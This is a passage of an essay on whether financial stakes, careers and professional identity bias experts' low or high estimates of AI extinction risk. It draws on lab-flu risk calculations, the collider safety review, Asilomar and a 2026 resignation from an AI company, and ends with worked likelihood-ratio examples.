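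These are guesses, and Russell presents them as such. He infers them from how bad the arguments are, but this is risky because people also argue badly when they have nothing at stake. One of his own examples suggests that experts can be wrong about the future of their field without being motivated to be. In the early 1930s Ernest Rutherford and other leading physicists were confident that nobody could extract energy from atoms, and in 1933 Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Rutherford had no obvious reason to want atomic energy to be impossible. If anything, success would have brought prestige to physics.

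Russell's target is also fairly narrow. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) points out that he defends a much weaker claim than the philosopher Nick Bostrom did, namely that if technology keeps advancing, AI will at some point become smarter than humans, and maybe we should worry about this. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% can accept that claim. Russell says only that he has yet to see a reasonable objection to his view, and even if nobody ever produces one, a low estimate isn't necessarily a form of denial.

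Russell says he has often seen researchers hear someone mention risks and jump to the conclusion that the person wants to ban their research. In 2019, when he wrote, this was mostly a mistake, because people who worried about AI were generally asking for more work on safety. It is less of a mistake in 2026, when the head of Anthropic has called for the whole industry to slow down. Researchers who dislike outside control now have a better reason to resist warnings than they did in 2019.

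However, a low estimate can cause dislike of regulation as easily as the dislike can cause a low estimate. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will think that rules against it are a waste of time. To show that the dislike came first, a critic would need evidence of people who opposed regulation before they had any view on AI risk, or of estimates that moved because proposed regulation changed, without any new evidence about the risk, and Russell offers neither.

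### Two calculations about a laboratory flu

Other scientists have had to judge whether their own work could cause a catastrophe, and a few published their calculations. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, led the creation of a strain of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby thought this kind of experiment too dangerous. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they nevertheless wrote that they strongly supported research on dangerous organisms and that almost all of it could proceed with little or no risk of an epidemic.

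They started from American records for 2004 to 2010, which showed four accidental infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year). They assumed a 5–60% chance that an infected worker would set off a wider outbreak. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01–0.1% chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the top of both ranges, one laboratory would cause an average of 1.4 million deaths a year.

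Fouchier told a symposium in December 2014 that he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones. A month later, he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He began with the same records and adjusted them for the conditions in his laboratory, where ten people had access to the virus.

| Adjustment | Basis | Risk divided by about |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus | Same records, counted per worker | 14 |
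| Airtight cabinets, training, staff working in pairs | His own assumption | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | Vaccine about 65% effective in healthy adults | 3 |
| Antiviral drug after any exposure | Drug about 80% effective | 5 |
| Infected staff would shed less virus | Assumption, citing earlier studies | 100 |
| Quarantine | One contact at most, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Assumption, citing ferret experiments | 2 |

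Together, these steps divide the risk by about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that an infection that spread beyond the worker would happen less than once in 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, sets the two results side by side, and notes that this is more than twice the age of the universe. (*Gain-of-Function Research* takes the comparison from an earlier critic of both calculations.)

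Some of Fouchier's reasoning is good. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average over many laboratories, most of them presumably less careful than his. They did not account for his airtight cabinets, and he knew far better than they did what those cabinets could do.

Other steps are weak, and a reader can see this without knowing who paid for the research. Fouchier admits that nobody knows how much his cabinets and training reduce the risk, then assumes "at least a factor of 10". His critics Lipsitch and Inglesby answered in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) that seeing no viral infections doesn't show that the rate is tiny. By the usual statistical rule, if nothing happens in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.15% a year (3 divided by 2,044). That upper limit is barely below the 0.2% they had started with. They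 added that laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan had seen accidental infections, and that most such infections go unreported.

Multiplying the safeguards together is also a problem, because several of them depend on somebody noticing the accident. Suppose that one infected worker in ten doesn't realise it, gets no antiviral drug, and goes home to family and friends. Quarantine then divides the average risk by about 9 instead of 100, even if it works as assumed for the other nine workers.

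The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific later put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of American research at 0.002–0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Even divided among 14 laboratories, the lower figure is over 40,000 times Fouchier's upper limit. This suggests his number was far too low, though Gryphon's estimate also depends on assumptions that have not been tested against a real pandemic.

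Fouchier declared a related patent and funding from the European Union and the US government. Every adjustment he made lowered his estimate of the risk. We would expect this from a scientist defending his life's work, but also from one whose laboratory was much safer than average. The dispute does show that someone can reach an absurdly small number through steps that each look fairly reasonable, much as small biases compound in the earlier example of an expert who discounts alarming evidence.

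A researcher can also underestimate risk without being biased if she considers only her own laboratory. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) notes that the risk from one laboratory in one year is probably low but grows when added up over many laboratories and years. If each laboratory has a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic each year, 14 laboratories working for twenty years have nearly a 3% chance of causing one. At 0.1%, the chance is 24%. Each scientist could still truthfully say that her own experiment was very unlikely to hurt anyone. Similarly, an AI researcher who reports that nothing in her laboratory looks dangerous may be right but still underestimate the risk from the whole industry.

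### The collider and Asilomar

One remark Russell collected was that nobody worries about black holes appearing near the Earth, so nobody should worry about superintelligent AI. He replied that if most physicists were trying to make such black holes, we would ask them whether it was safe. People did ask physicists a similar question before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008. Some feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet.

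CERN, the laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider, commissioned reviews of its safety, and most of the physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked there. They had a conflict of interest, since finding that the collider was dangerous could have stopped a project they and their colleagues had spent decades on. But their main argument didn't require anyone to trust them. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce, and those bodies have survived.

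A careful sceptic could object that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists answered by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such objects and have also survived. Outsiders might not follow the details, but physicists who didn't work at CERN could check them. Conflict of interest mattered less because the evidence was public and cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions in nature.

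AI researchers have no evidence comparable to cosmic rays, whether their estimates are low or high, so an outsider has to rely more on the researchers' judgement.

Genetic engineering is the best counterexample to the claim that scientists always play down danger to keep control of their work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared this could endanger human health and the environment. *Human Compatible* recounts that two meetings at Asilomar in California, in 1973 and 1975, led first to a moratorium on such experiments and then to safety rules matched to the danger of each type. The biologists ruled out some experiments altogether, including some with toxin genes. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the country's basic medical research, turned their recommendations into official guidelines.

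These scientists raised the alarm about their own work, even though they had careers, reputations and grants to protect. They probably wrote rules for themselves partly so that politicians wouldn't write stricter ones, which would make Asilomar partly an example of the dislike of regulation. But a scientist who cared only about avoiding outside control would have done better to say nothing, since the public could hardly have demanded rules for a technique it had never heard of.

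The biologists gave up less by holding back than AI researchers would. The moratorium was temporary and covered only certain experiments, and most participants could expect to resume the work under new rules. They could admit a danger without concluding that they had wasted their careers. If professional identity does lower estimates, it should lower them less among AI researchers who see a way to make the technology safe than among those who think the only remedy is to stop.

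### What insiders reply

AI researchers have often answered that outsiders are afraid because they don't understand the technology. This reply has some merit, because learning how a system works can dispel a fear that seemed reasonable before. People who build language models know many mundane ways the models fail, just as the virologist Ron Fouchier knew the isolators he used to contain his viruses.

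But insiders disagree among themselves. Russell mentions a *Popular Science* article whose headline claimed that AI researchers "know better" than Bill Gates. The four researchers it relied on had all said in their interviews that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue. He adds that Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, who helped to found the field, also raised concerns. Knowledge of today's systems may also be a poor guide to later ones. ChatGPT surprised even Bengio, a leading expert on neural networks.

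Scientific norms could also lower public estimates without any bias. Scientists learn not to claim more than they can show, and nobody can run a controlled experiment on human extinction. Bengio illustrates this with two physicists who discussed in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi gave it about a 10% chance and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. An AI researcher who shares Fermi's view of caution may call extinction "speculative" in public, and a journalist may report this as a belief that the risk is near zero.

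If this is common, some low estimates are really refusals to estimate, and they should rise when an interviewer asks for a number instead of a comment. The norm can't explain LeCun's figure of under 0.01%, though, because it is a precise, confident claim about something nobody has measured.

People who work on AI danger have an identity to protect too. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include AI safety workers, both call themselves AI doomers. In discussing this, they concede that doomers have their own coping mechanisms and delusions, which are harder to see from inside the camp. Ivanov says that AI safety work is "a lot of fun" and that he wouldn't exchange it for any other job. He also says that he is an anxious person, and that he thought about AI risk much less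 during a couple of months when he was too ill to work.

This last remark is the closest their conversation comes to testing whether a professional stake affects someone's concern about AI risk. Ivanov's concern fell when he stopped doing the job that depended on it, although the danger presumably hadn't changed. But he reports thinking about the risk less, which doesn't mean he thought it was smaller, and people who are ill think less about most things. Meindertsma, by contrast, would gain some peace of mind by deciding that he was wrong, because he finds the work much less enjoyable than his ordinary programming job and sometimes has to ignore the danger to keep going.

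People with no professional identity in AI to defend can also be in denial about the risk. Ivanov's mother told him that she wanted to believe he was mistaken, and Meindertsma keeps meeting people who would rather not think about the subject. Some of what critics attribute to AI researchers' pride may therefore be the ordinary wish not to hear that everyone might die.

Many people at the centre of the field don't deny the danger, which is a bigger problem for the accusation. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to a book that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, compares AI developers with inventors who deluded themselves, such as Thomas Midgley, who gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. But it concedes that the heads of many leading AI laboratories are different, because they acknowledge the threat and carry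 on. They have evidently kept their self-respect without a low estimate, perhaps by believing that the technology will be safer in their hands than in a rival's. If that belief lets people feel they have done good, a researcher who needs comfort doesn't have to get it from a low estimate.

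## The opposite accusation: that high estimates serve hype, funding or regulatory capture

Many critics suspect that AI executives and researchers warn of extinction because they gain from doing so. These critics have at least four kinds of gain in mind, each going to different people.

| Version | Who gains | How a high estimate is supposed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | AI companies and their shareholders | A product that could end humanity sounds powerful, so investors and customers pay more for it |
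| Regulatory capture | Companies already in the lead | Frightened governments pass rules that small rivals and makers of free models can't meet |
| Distraction | Companies whose products do harm now | Politicians and journalists worry about extinction instead of jobs, copyright or surveillance |
| Donors and careers | Safety researchers and campaigners | Donors who fear extinction pay people to work on it |

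Each version needs the same three premises as the accusation against low estimates: people gain from giving the estimate, such gains tend to distort what people think or say, and the reasons offered are too weak to support the estimate alone. The experiments with debaters support the second premise equally well for both accusations. Hinton has admitted that such numbers are wild guesses, so the reasons for high estimates are open to question too. The four versions differ mainly in how strong the evidence is that a high estimate benefits whoever gives it.

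### Danger as an advertisement

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, thinks extinction warnings help sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The columnist Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026). Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, uses the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it.

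A warning raises a company's value only if investors take it as a sign of power and this adds more value than the fear removes. Suppose an investor thinks a company's AI has a 40% chance of becoming powerful enough to make the company worth $4 trillion, and that the company will otherwise be worth nothing. She values it at $1.6 trillion. Then its chief scientist says the technology might kill everyone. She takes this as a sign of progress and raises her estimate from 40% to 50%, but she now thinks governments might ban anything so powerful. If she puts the chance of a ban at 20%, the company is worth 50% × 80% × $4 trillion, which is $1.6 trillion again. The warning raises her valuation only if she puts the chance of a ban below 20%.

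Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, suspects that today's investors reward companies whose AI seems dangerous, because they take the danger as a sign of a technical lead. She said this on a podcast and added that the companies may be showing off unintentionally, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

The public seems less impressed than investors by warnings about AI. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects worth roughly $130 billion, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Much of that opposition is about electricity bills, so it doesn't measure how much talk of extinction harms AI companies.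 But a company that frightens people further may lose the land and electricity it needs, even if its warnings appeal to investors.

One example of exaggeration is a story about GPT-4 rather than a risk estimate. OpenAI published the story in the model's system card, a report on how a model was trained and how it failed in tests, and people have been retelling it ever since. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved, which made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. The article suggests that this is perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy", and it is right to hedge, because carelessness could also explain the omission.

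Critics also quote remarks that were not about extinction estimates. In April 2026 Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to a company that builds a bomb and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He was talking about a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations while warning about its hacking abilities. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival and, as Olson recalls, himself said in 2023 that "we face existential risk".

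In June 2026, when both companies were preparing for initial public offerings (IPOs), Marcus called their talk of a possible slowdown "pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. He thought they were trying to calm a public backlash. If he was right, fear of AI was already hurting the companies and they were using reassurance as marketing, which is nearly the reverse of what Serazio describes.

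### Newport's dilemma

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks AI companies do much the same, and calls it "doom trolling". He argues that if they believe their products might destroy the economy or the species, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

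The argument may well show that the companies are behaving badly, but not that their warnings are insincere, because people often keep doing things they believe are harmful. One of Newport's readers replied that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew the risks of their product and kept selling it. Another reader objected that those companies hid the danger, while AI companies advertise it. The objection is fair, but the example still shows that a company can keep selling a product it believes is dangerous.

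AI developers also have a reason to continue that Ford lacks. Goedecke explains in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many of them expect the first superintelligence to prevent anyone from building a second. Suppose a researcher thinks that somebody will build one whatever she does, and that the chance of extinction is 20% if a rival gets there first and 10% if her own company does. Resigning could then make extinction more likely. A Ford engineer can't prevent fires in other companies' trucks by building trucks at Ford. The researcher's figures may be self-serving, but what helps her case is the claim that her company is twice as safe as its rivals. She doesn't need to put her own company's risk as high as 10%, and her work would be easier to defend if that estimate were lower.

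Some of the warnings were also published too early to have been invented to sell shares in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to shape the AI safety movement, has warned in papers since at least 2008 that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life, as Goedecke points out. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he and others founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

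The dates are weaker evidence of why companies repeat the warnings now. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI, which was meant to compete with DeepMind after Google bought it. The fear is older than OpenAI, but it probably helped the company raise money from the start.

### Rules that shut out rivals

In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open models, which anyone can download and run, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He thought lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly harm developers of open models, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

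Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If the required safety tests cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend all of it. Makers of open models also can't withdraw a model once other people have copied it.

Hinton replied to Ng on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, a "datapoint" that he said did not fit this conspiracy theory. LeCun then told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. According to VentureBeat, LeCun also accused some technology leaders of a superiority complex because they seemed to think AI was safe in their own hands but not in the public's.

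LeCun's charge is easier to believe than Ng's, but it gives less reason to doubt anyone's estimate. If Hinton helps large companies without meaning to, their gain did not shape his opinion, though it might explain why the public hears so much from him. LeCun also had a stake in the argument, because his employer, Meta, released open models. He boasted that at least one big company was doing so and "not lying about AI existential risk".

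Hinton's departure from Google doesn't refute Ng, because one scientist's sincerity isn't evidence of what lobbyists were doing. A better objection is that many of the largest companies weren't spreading the fear. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. When California proposed binding safety rules in 2024, Google and OpenAI opposed them, which is hard to explain if they wanted such rules to shut out their rivals.

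David Sacks, who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, also accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors, according to The Star. The accusation fits Anthropic better than Big Tech as a whole, because Anthropic's chief executive has asked for outside controls and a slower pace. But a company that honestly expected AI to be so dangerous would ask for them too.

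Other critics think the warnings have the opposite effect. According to an editor's note from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the story that AI is dangerous "helps keep regulators at bay". The two claims could both be true if fear led to mild rules that the companies had helped to write, instead of stricter ones. To test that, a critic would have to name the rules, because a company can't have frightened politicians both to bring about a law and to prevent it.

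### Attention to present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, said in 2023 that large technology companies were exploiting a "quasi-religious ideology" about extinction to promote their products. She and others argued that talk of extinction distracted people from copyright theft and lost jobs. In 2026 she still argued that the real danger was present-day surveillance and growing concentrations of power.

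James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, that people debating whether a future AI might eliminate humanity aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. He thinks governments have followed the same pattern. A US executive order on AI placed its strictest requirements on very large models, including ones that nobody had built yet, and Britain set up a taskforce for extreme and hypothetical risks.

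In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives make present harms look small by pointing to enormous future ones, whereas tobacco companies answered unwelcome findings by asking for more research. He dates the shift toward future harms to 2023, when politicians were negotiating the European Union's AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. He says that within months she was trying to weaken much of the AI Act.

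The timing suggests a strategy, but 2023 was also the year GPT-4 appeared and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public, and those events alone could have changed politicians' minds. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked than that they secretly agreed on it.

The distraction accusation also assumes that people who worry about extinction worry less about other problems. O'Sullivan's examples are mixed, since he grants that the executive order also dealt with civil rights and labour and that the AI Act tries to regulate present harms. Lichtenberg suggests that in 2026 the two kinds of worry reinforced each other, because people already angry about data centres were more willing to listen to warnings about extinction.

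Even if the companies did plan a distraction, this wouldn't tell us how likely extinction is. A government could reasonably deal with surveillance first while believing that the long-term risk was 10%. Whittaker also calls the extinction argument "unmoored from scientific evidence", and that part of her criticism does bear on the estimate.

### Donors and careers

People who don't sell AI can also gain from alarm about it. Much of the money for AI safety research has come from philanthropists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation. O'Sullivan argues that this money shapes what researchers study. He says that it has paid for institutes and policy groups, and that young researchers see where the money and prestige are and choose to study superintelligence rather than present harms.

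Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article that defends Sacks, gives some figures. It lists grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended in 2025:

- $516,000 for Encode AI, which helped to shape California's AI legislation
- $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute
- more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, warns that AI could kill everyone.

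Tallinn also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in May 2021. In the article's account, he is therefore both an early owner of the company and a funder of groups that warn about what such companies are building.

By these figures, the grants come to a little over $4 million, about 1/20,000 of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. But Thompson's rule is to compare a gain with the recipient's normal income, and a small organisation may need a million-dollar grant to pay its staff. An employee who came to believe that the risk was 0.01% might have to look for other work. That is a conflict of interest, and people who bring up Huang's shares should mention it too.

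The size of the estimates is harder to explain this way. At a risk of 0.1%, the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people is 8 million, which by effective altruists' reasoning is more than enough to justify the grants. Their organisations therefore have a reason to avoid an estimate of zero, but much less reason to prefer 20% to 1%. A higher number might still help them compete for money with people who work on pandemics. Selection probably explains more than bias does, since donors who fear extinction look for researchers who already fear it.

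Some groups that warn about AI are also openly hostile to the companies their warnings supposedly benefit. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, joined other critics in attacking Anthropic's "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the criticism as a challenge to the company's safety branding ahead of its share sale. If the movement's warnings were meant to advertise Anthropic, it would be strange to tell investors before the sale that the company's best-known selling point was false.

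### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 critics applied all four versions to a single event. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

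Hubinger endorsed the warning that same evening. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought the risk from current models was low but worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems began to improve themselves. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, he also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system, which means making sure it wants what people want.

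Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If he is right, both sides can cite this, because senior staff know more about the technology and presumably also own more shares.

Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and Coxon resigned after four. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The company went public in November, at about the time he would have received his shares, so staying and keeping quiet for two more months could have made him a lot of money. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks that leaving without shares shields him from the charge that he stood to make millions from the public offering.

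This defense is incomplete because Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing. He stood to gain from his warning if fear makes AI companies more valuable, as the hype accusation holds, and to lose savings if it makes them less valuable. But he had accused OpenAI by name of acting irresponsibly and wanted governments to intervene or the industry to slow down, an unlikely approach for someone trying to promote its shares.

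Many people nevertheless read the episode as marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a sale that might value it at $2 trillion. According to Amuse on X, Sacks pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published its story about the resignation roughly 18 minutes before Coxon's post, so somebody had evidently briefed the newspaper. The newsletter adds that three advocates of AI regulation or safety had shared the post within 15 minutes. The timing is good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement, but people who resign in protest usually want publicity, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic planned it. The newsletter also concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

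A more serious complaint was that Coxon offered no proof. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Insiders may know more than they can publish. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the companies use their new models weeks before the public does and see early training results for later ones. Their warnings therefore deserve modest extra weight, but no more than that, because outsiders can't check what the insiders saw.

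The episode was poor advertising. In Altman's comparison, the company that built the bomb also has a shelter to sell, but Hubinger told the public that there was no shelter yet. Within two days, Senator Ted Cruz, usually one of the most vocal advocates of beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for his colleagues. Axios described the AI companies as "in full panic" over the politics.

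Anthropic couldn't have counted on the attention either. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from its safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", his post got only about a million views. The concern also predated September, since more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development.

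Anthropic may still have benefited without planning to. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and he thinks their warnings help to sell AI anyway. But if Hubinger arrived at his estimate for reasons unconnected with the share sale, any resulting profit is no reason to lower the estimate. Critics would need evidence that the sale changed what he believed or said. His figure was not unusual for the field, since it matches the bottom of the range Hinton had been giving for years.

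### Where the two accusations collide

Some critics say that AI companies gain from low risk estimates, while others, often discussing the same company, say that they gain from high ones. Both could be right if the gain depends on how frightened people are. To an investor, for example, a little fear makes a company look advanced, but a lot of fear makes a ban look likely. The most profitable message would then be that AI is formidable and that the company has it under control. Self-interest would explain that message better than it explains LeCun's estimate of under 0.01%, or Hubinger's of over 10% with no plan.

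The companies' advisers may have reached a similar conclusion. A June 2026 headline in The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) claimed that bankers wanted the fear toned down before the share sales. If so, people with a direct interest in a high share price thought the warnings had gone too far.

Critics of low estimates can cite the record of tobacco and oil companies, but critics of high estimates lack a similar precedent. Kayser-Bril calls the AI companies' method radically new and notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. This novelty somewhat weakens his case, because it is difficult to find an earlier industry that profited from warning that its own product might kill everyone. Companies that sell burglar alarms or antivirus software do profit from fear, but the fear is of criminals rather than of the products themselves.

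## What a motive proves about an estimate

Suppose a critic could prove that Nvidia's revenue lowered Huang's estimate, or that a grant raised a safety researcher's. This would explain how the estimate came about, but it wouldn't show whether the estimate was right. People sometimes reach true conclusions for bad reasons. An expert whose shares lead him to call the risk low is still correct if the risk is low.

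### Why a motive can't refute an argument

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without examining the claim itself. C. S. Lewis described one form of it in a 1941 essay and named it Bulverism, after its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponent is wrong and then explain what caused the mistake.

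Lewis's rule is to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong". His own example is a man who does his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. The man's friends may suspect wishful thinking, but they can find out only by checking the sum, not by studying his psychology. His wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, when they may help to explain the mistake.

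Huang broke this rule when he inferred ulterior motives from warnings that made no sense to him. A critic who answers his argument about "god AI" by quoting Nvidia's share price breaks it too. If Huang's wealth is the only objection anyone has raised to his 0% estimate, that objection fails, but the estimate has exactly as much support as it had before.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) follow Lewis's order in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They break the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms into premises and test them without asking who holds them or why. One premise is that such talk increased hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth. They think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted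 the money and the fear followed. This leaves the premise unproven but does not show that it is false.

One of these researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. Dismissing the paper because of his employer would be Bulverism. Readers can test whether the paper is right by looking for the evidence of causation that the researchers say is missing.

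### When an expert's word is the evidence

Lewis's friends could check the sum, but most people who hear Hinton's 10–20% estimate have to take it on trust. They treat his saying it as evidence, much as they would treat a thermometer reading.

A motive can make an expert likely to give a low estimate of AI risk whether or not the risk is low. The estimate may still be correct, but its value as evidence depends on how likely the expert would have been to give it if the risk were high. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right on a mild day, but nobody can learn the temperature from it, because it would also show 20 degrees in a blizzard.

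An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk from AI is either low or high, and a reader thinks the two equally likely. She asks an independent expert, who says "low" 80% of the time if the risk is low and 30% of the time if it is high. He is therefore 2.67 times as likely to say "low" if the risk is low as if it is high (80 divided by 30), a figure called the likelihood ratio. If he says "low", multiplying her starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 2.67 to 1, so she should be 73% confident that the risk is low.

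Now suppose the expert has a stake that makes him say "low" regardless 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time he answers as the independent expert would. His chance of saying "low" is

- in the low-risk world, 60% + 40% × 80% = 92%
- in the high-risk world, 60% + 40% × 30% = 72%

The likelihood ratio falls to 1.28, so his estimate is weak evidence, and the reader should be only 56% confident that the risk is low.

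If the risk of extinction is 0.1% in one world and 20% in the other, the reader's estimate was about 10% before she asked anyone. If an expert she believed was independent told her the risk was low, her estimate would fall to 5.5%. If she then learned that he had a stake, she should raise it to 8.8%.

### Statements against interest

However, if the expert with this stake says "high", against his interest, his answer is as strong evidence as an independent expert's. He can say "high" only when the stake hasn't decided his answer, which happens 40% of the time whether the risk is low or high. His chance of saying "high" is therefore 8% if the risk is low (40% × 20%) and 28% if it is high (40% × 70%). The ratio is 3.5, the same as for an independent expert (70 divided by 20), so the reader should be 78% confident that the risk is high.

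On these assumptions, such a statement should not count for more than a neutral expert's, though people often feel that it should. But the assumptions describe someone whose stake decides the answer regardless of the evidence, as it would if they were lying, whereas motivated reasoners, in Kunda's account, give way when the evidence is strong enough.

To represent a motivated reasoner, suppose that the expert finds strong evidence of danger 30% of the time in the high-risk world and weak evidence another 40% of the time. In the low-risk world the figures are 5% and 15%. An independent expert says "high" on either kind of evidence, which gives the same 70% and 20% as before. A motivated expert explains away weak evidence and says "high" only when the evidence is strong. Her "high" is then six times as probable in the high-risk world as in the low-risk world, and it should make the reader 86%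 confident that the risk is high. The common feeling is right about her, because she would have dismissed weaker evidence.

The calculation works the same way for someone who gains from alarm, such as a campaigner whose donors fear extinction. If the stake makes him say "high" regardless of the evidence 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio for his "high" falls to 1.29, while the ratio for his "low" is still 2.67.

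The head of an AI company may be biased toward high risk estimates, because alarm might attract investors, and also toward low ones, because alarm might attract regulators. Suppose each bias determines the estimate 30% of the time.

| Expert | Chance of "low" if risk is low | Chance of "low" if risk is high | Ratio in favour of low risk after "low" | Ratio in favour of high risk after "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
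| Independent | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 3.50 |
| Gains from a low estimate | 92% | 72% | 1.28 | 3.50 |
| Gains from a high estimate | 32% | 12% | 2.67 | 1.29 |
| Company head with both biases | 62% | 42% | 1.48 | 1.53 |

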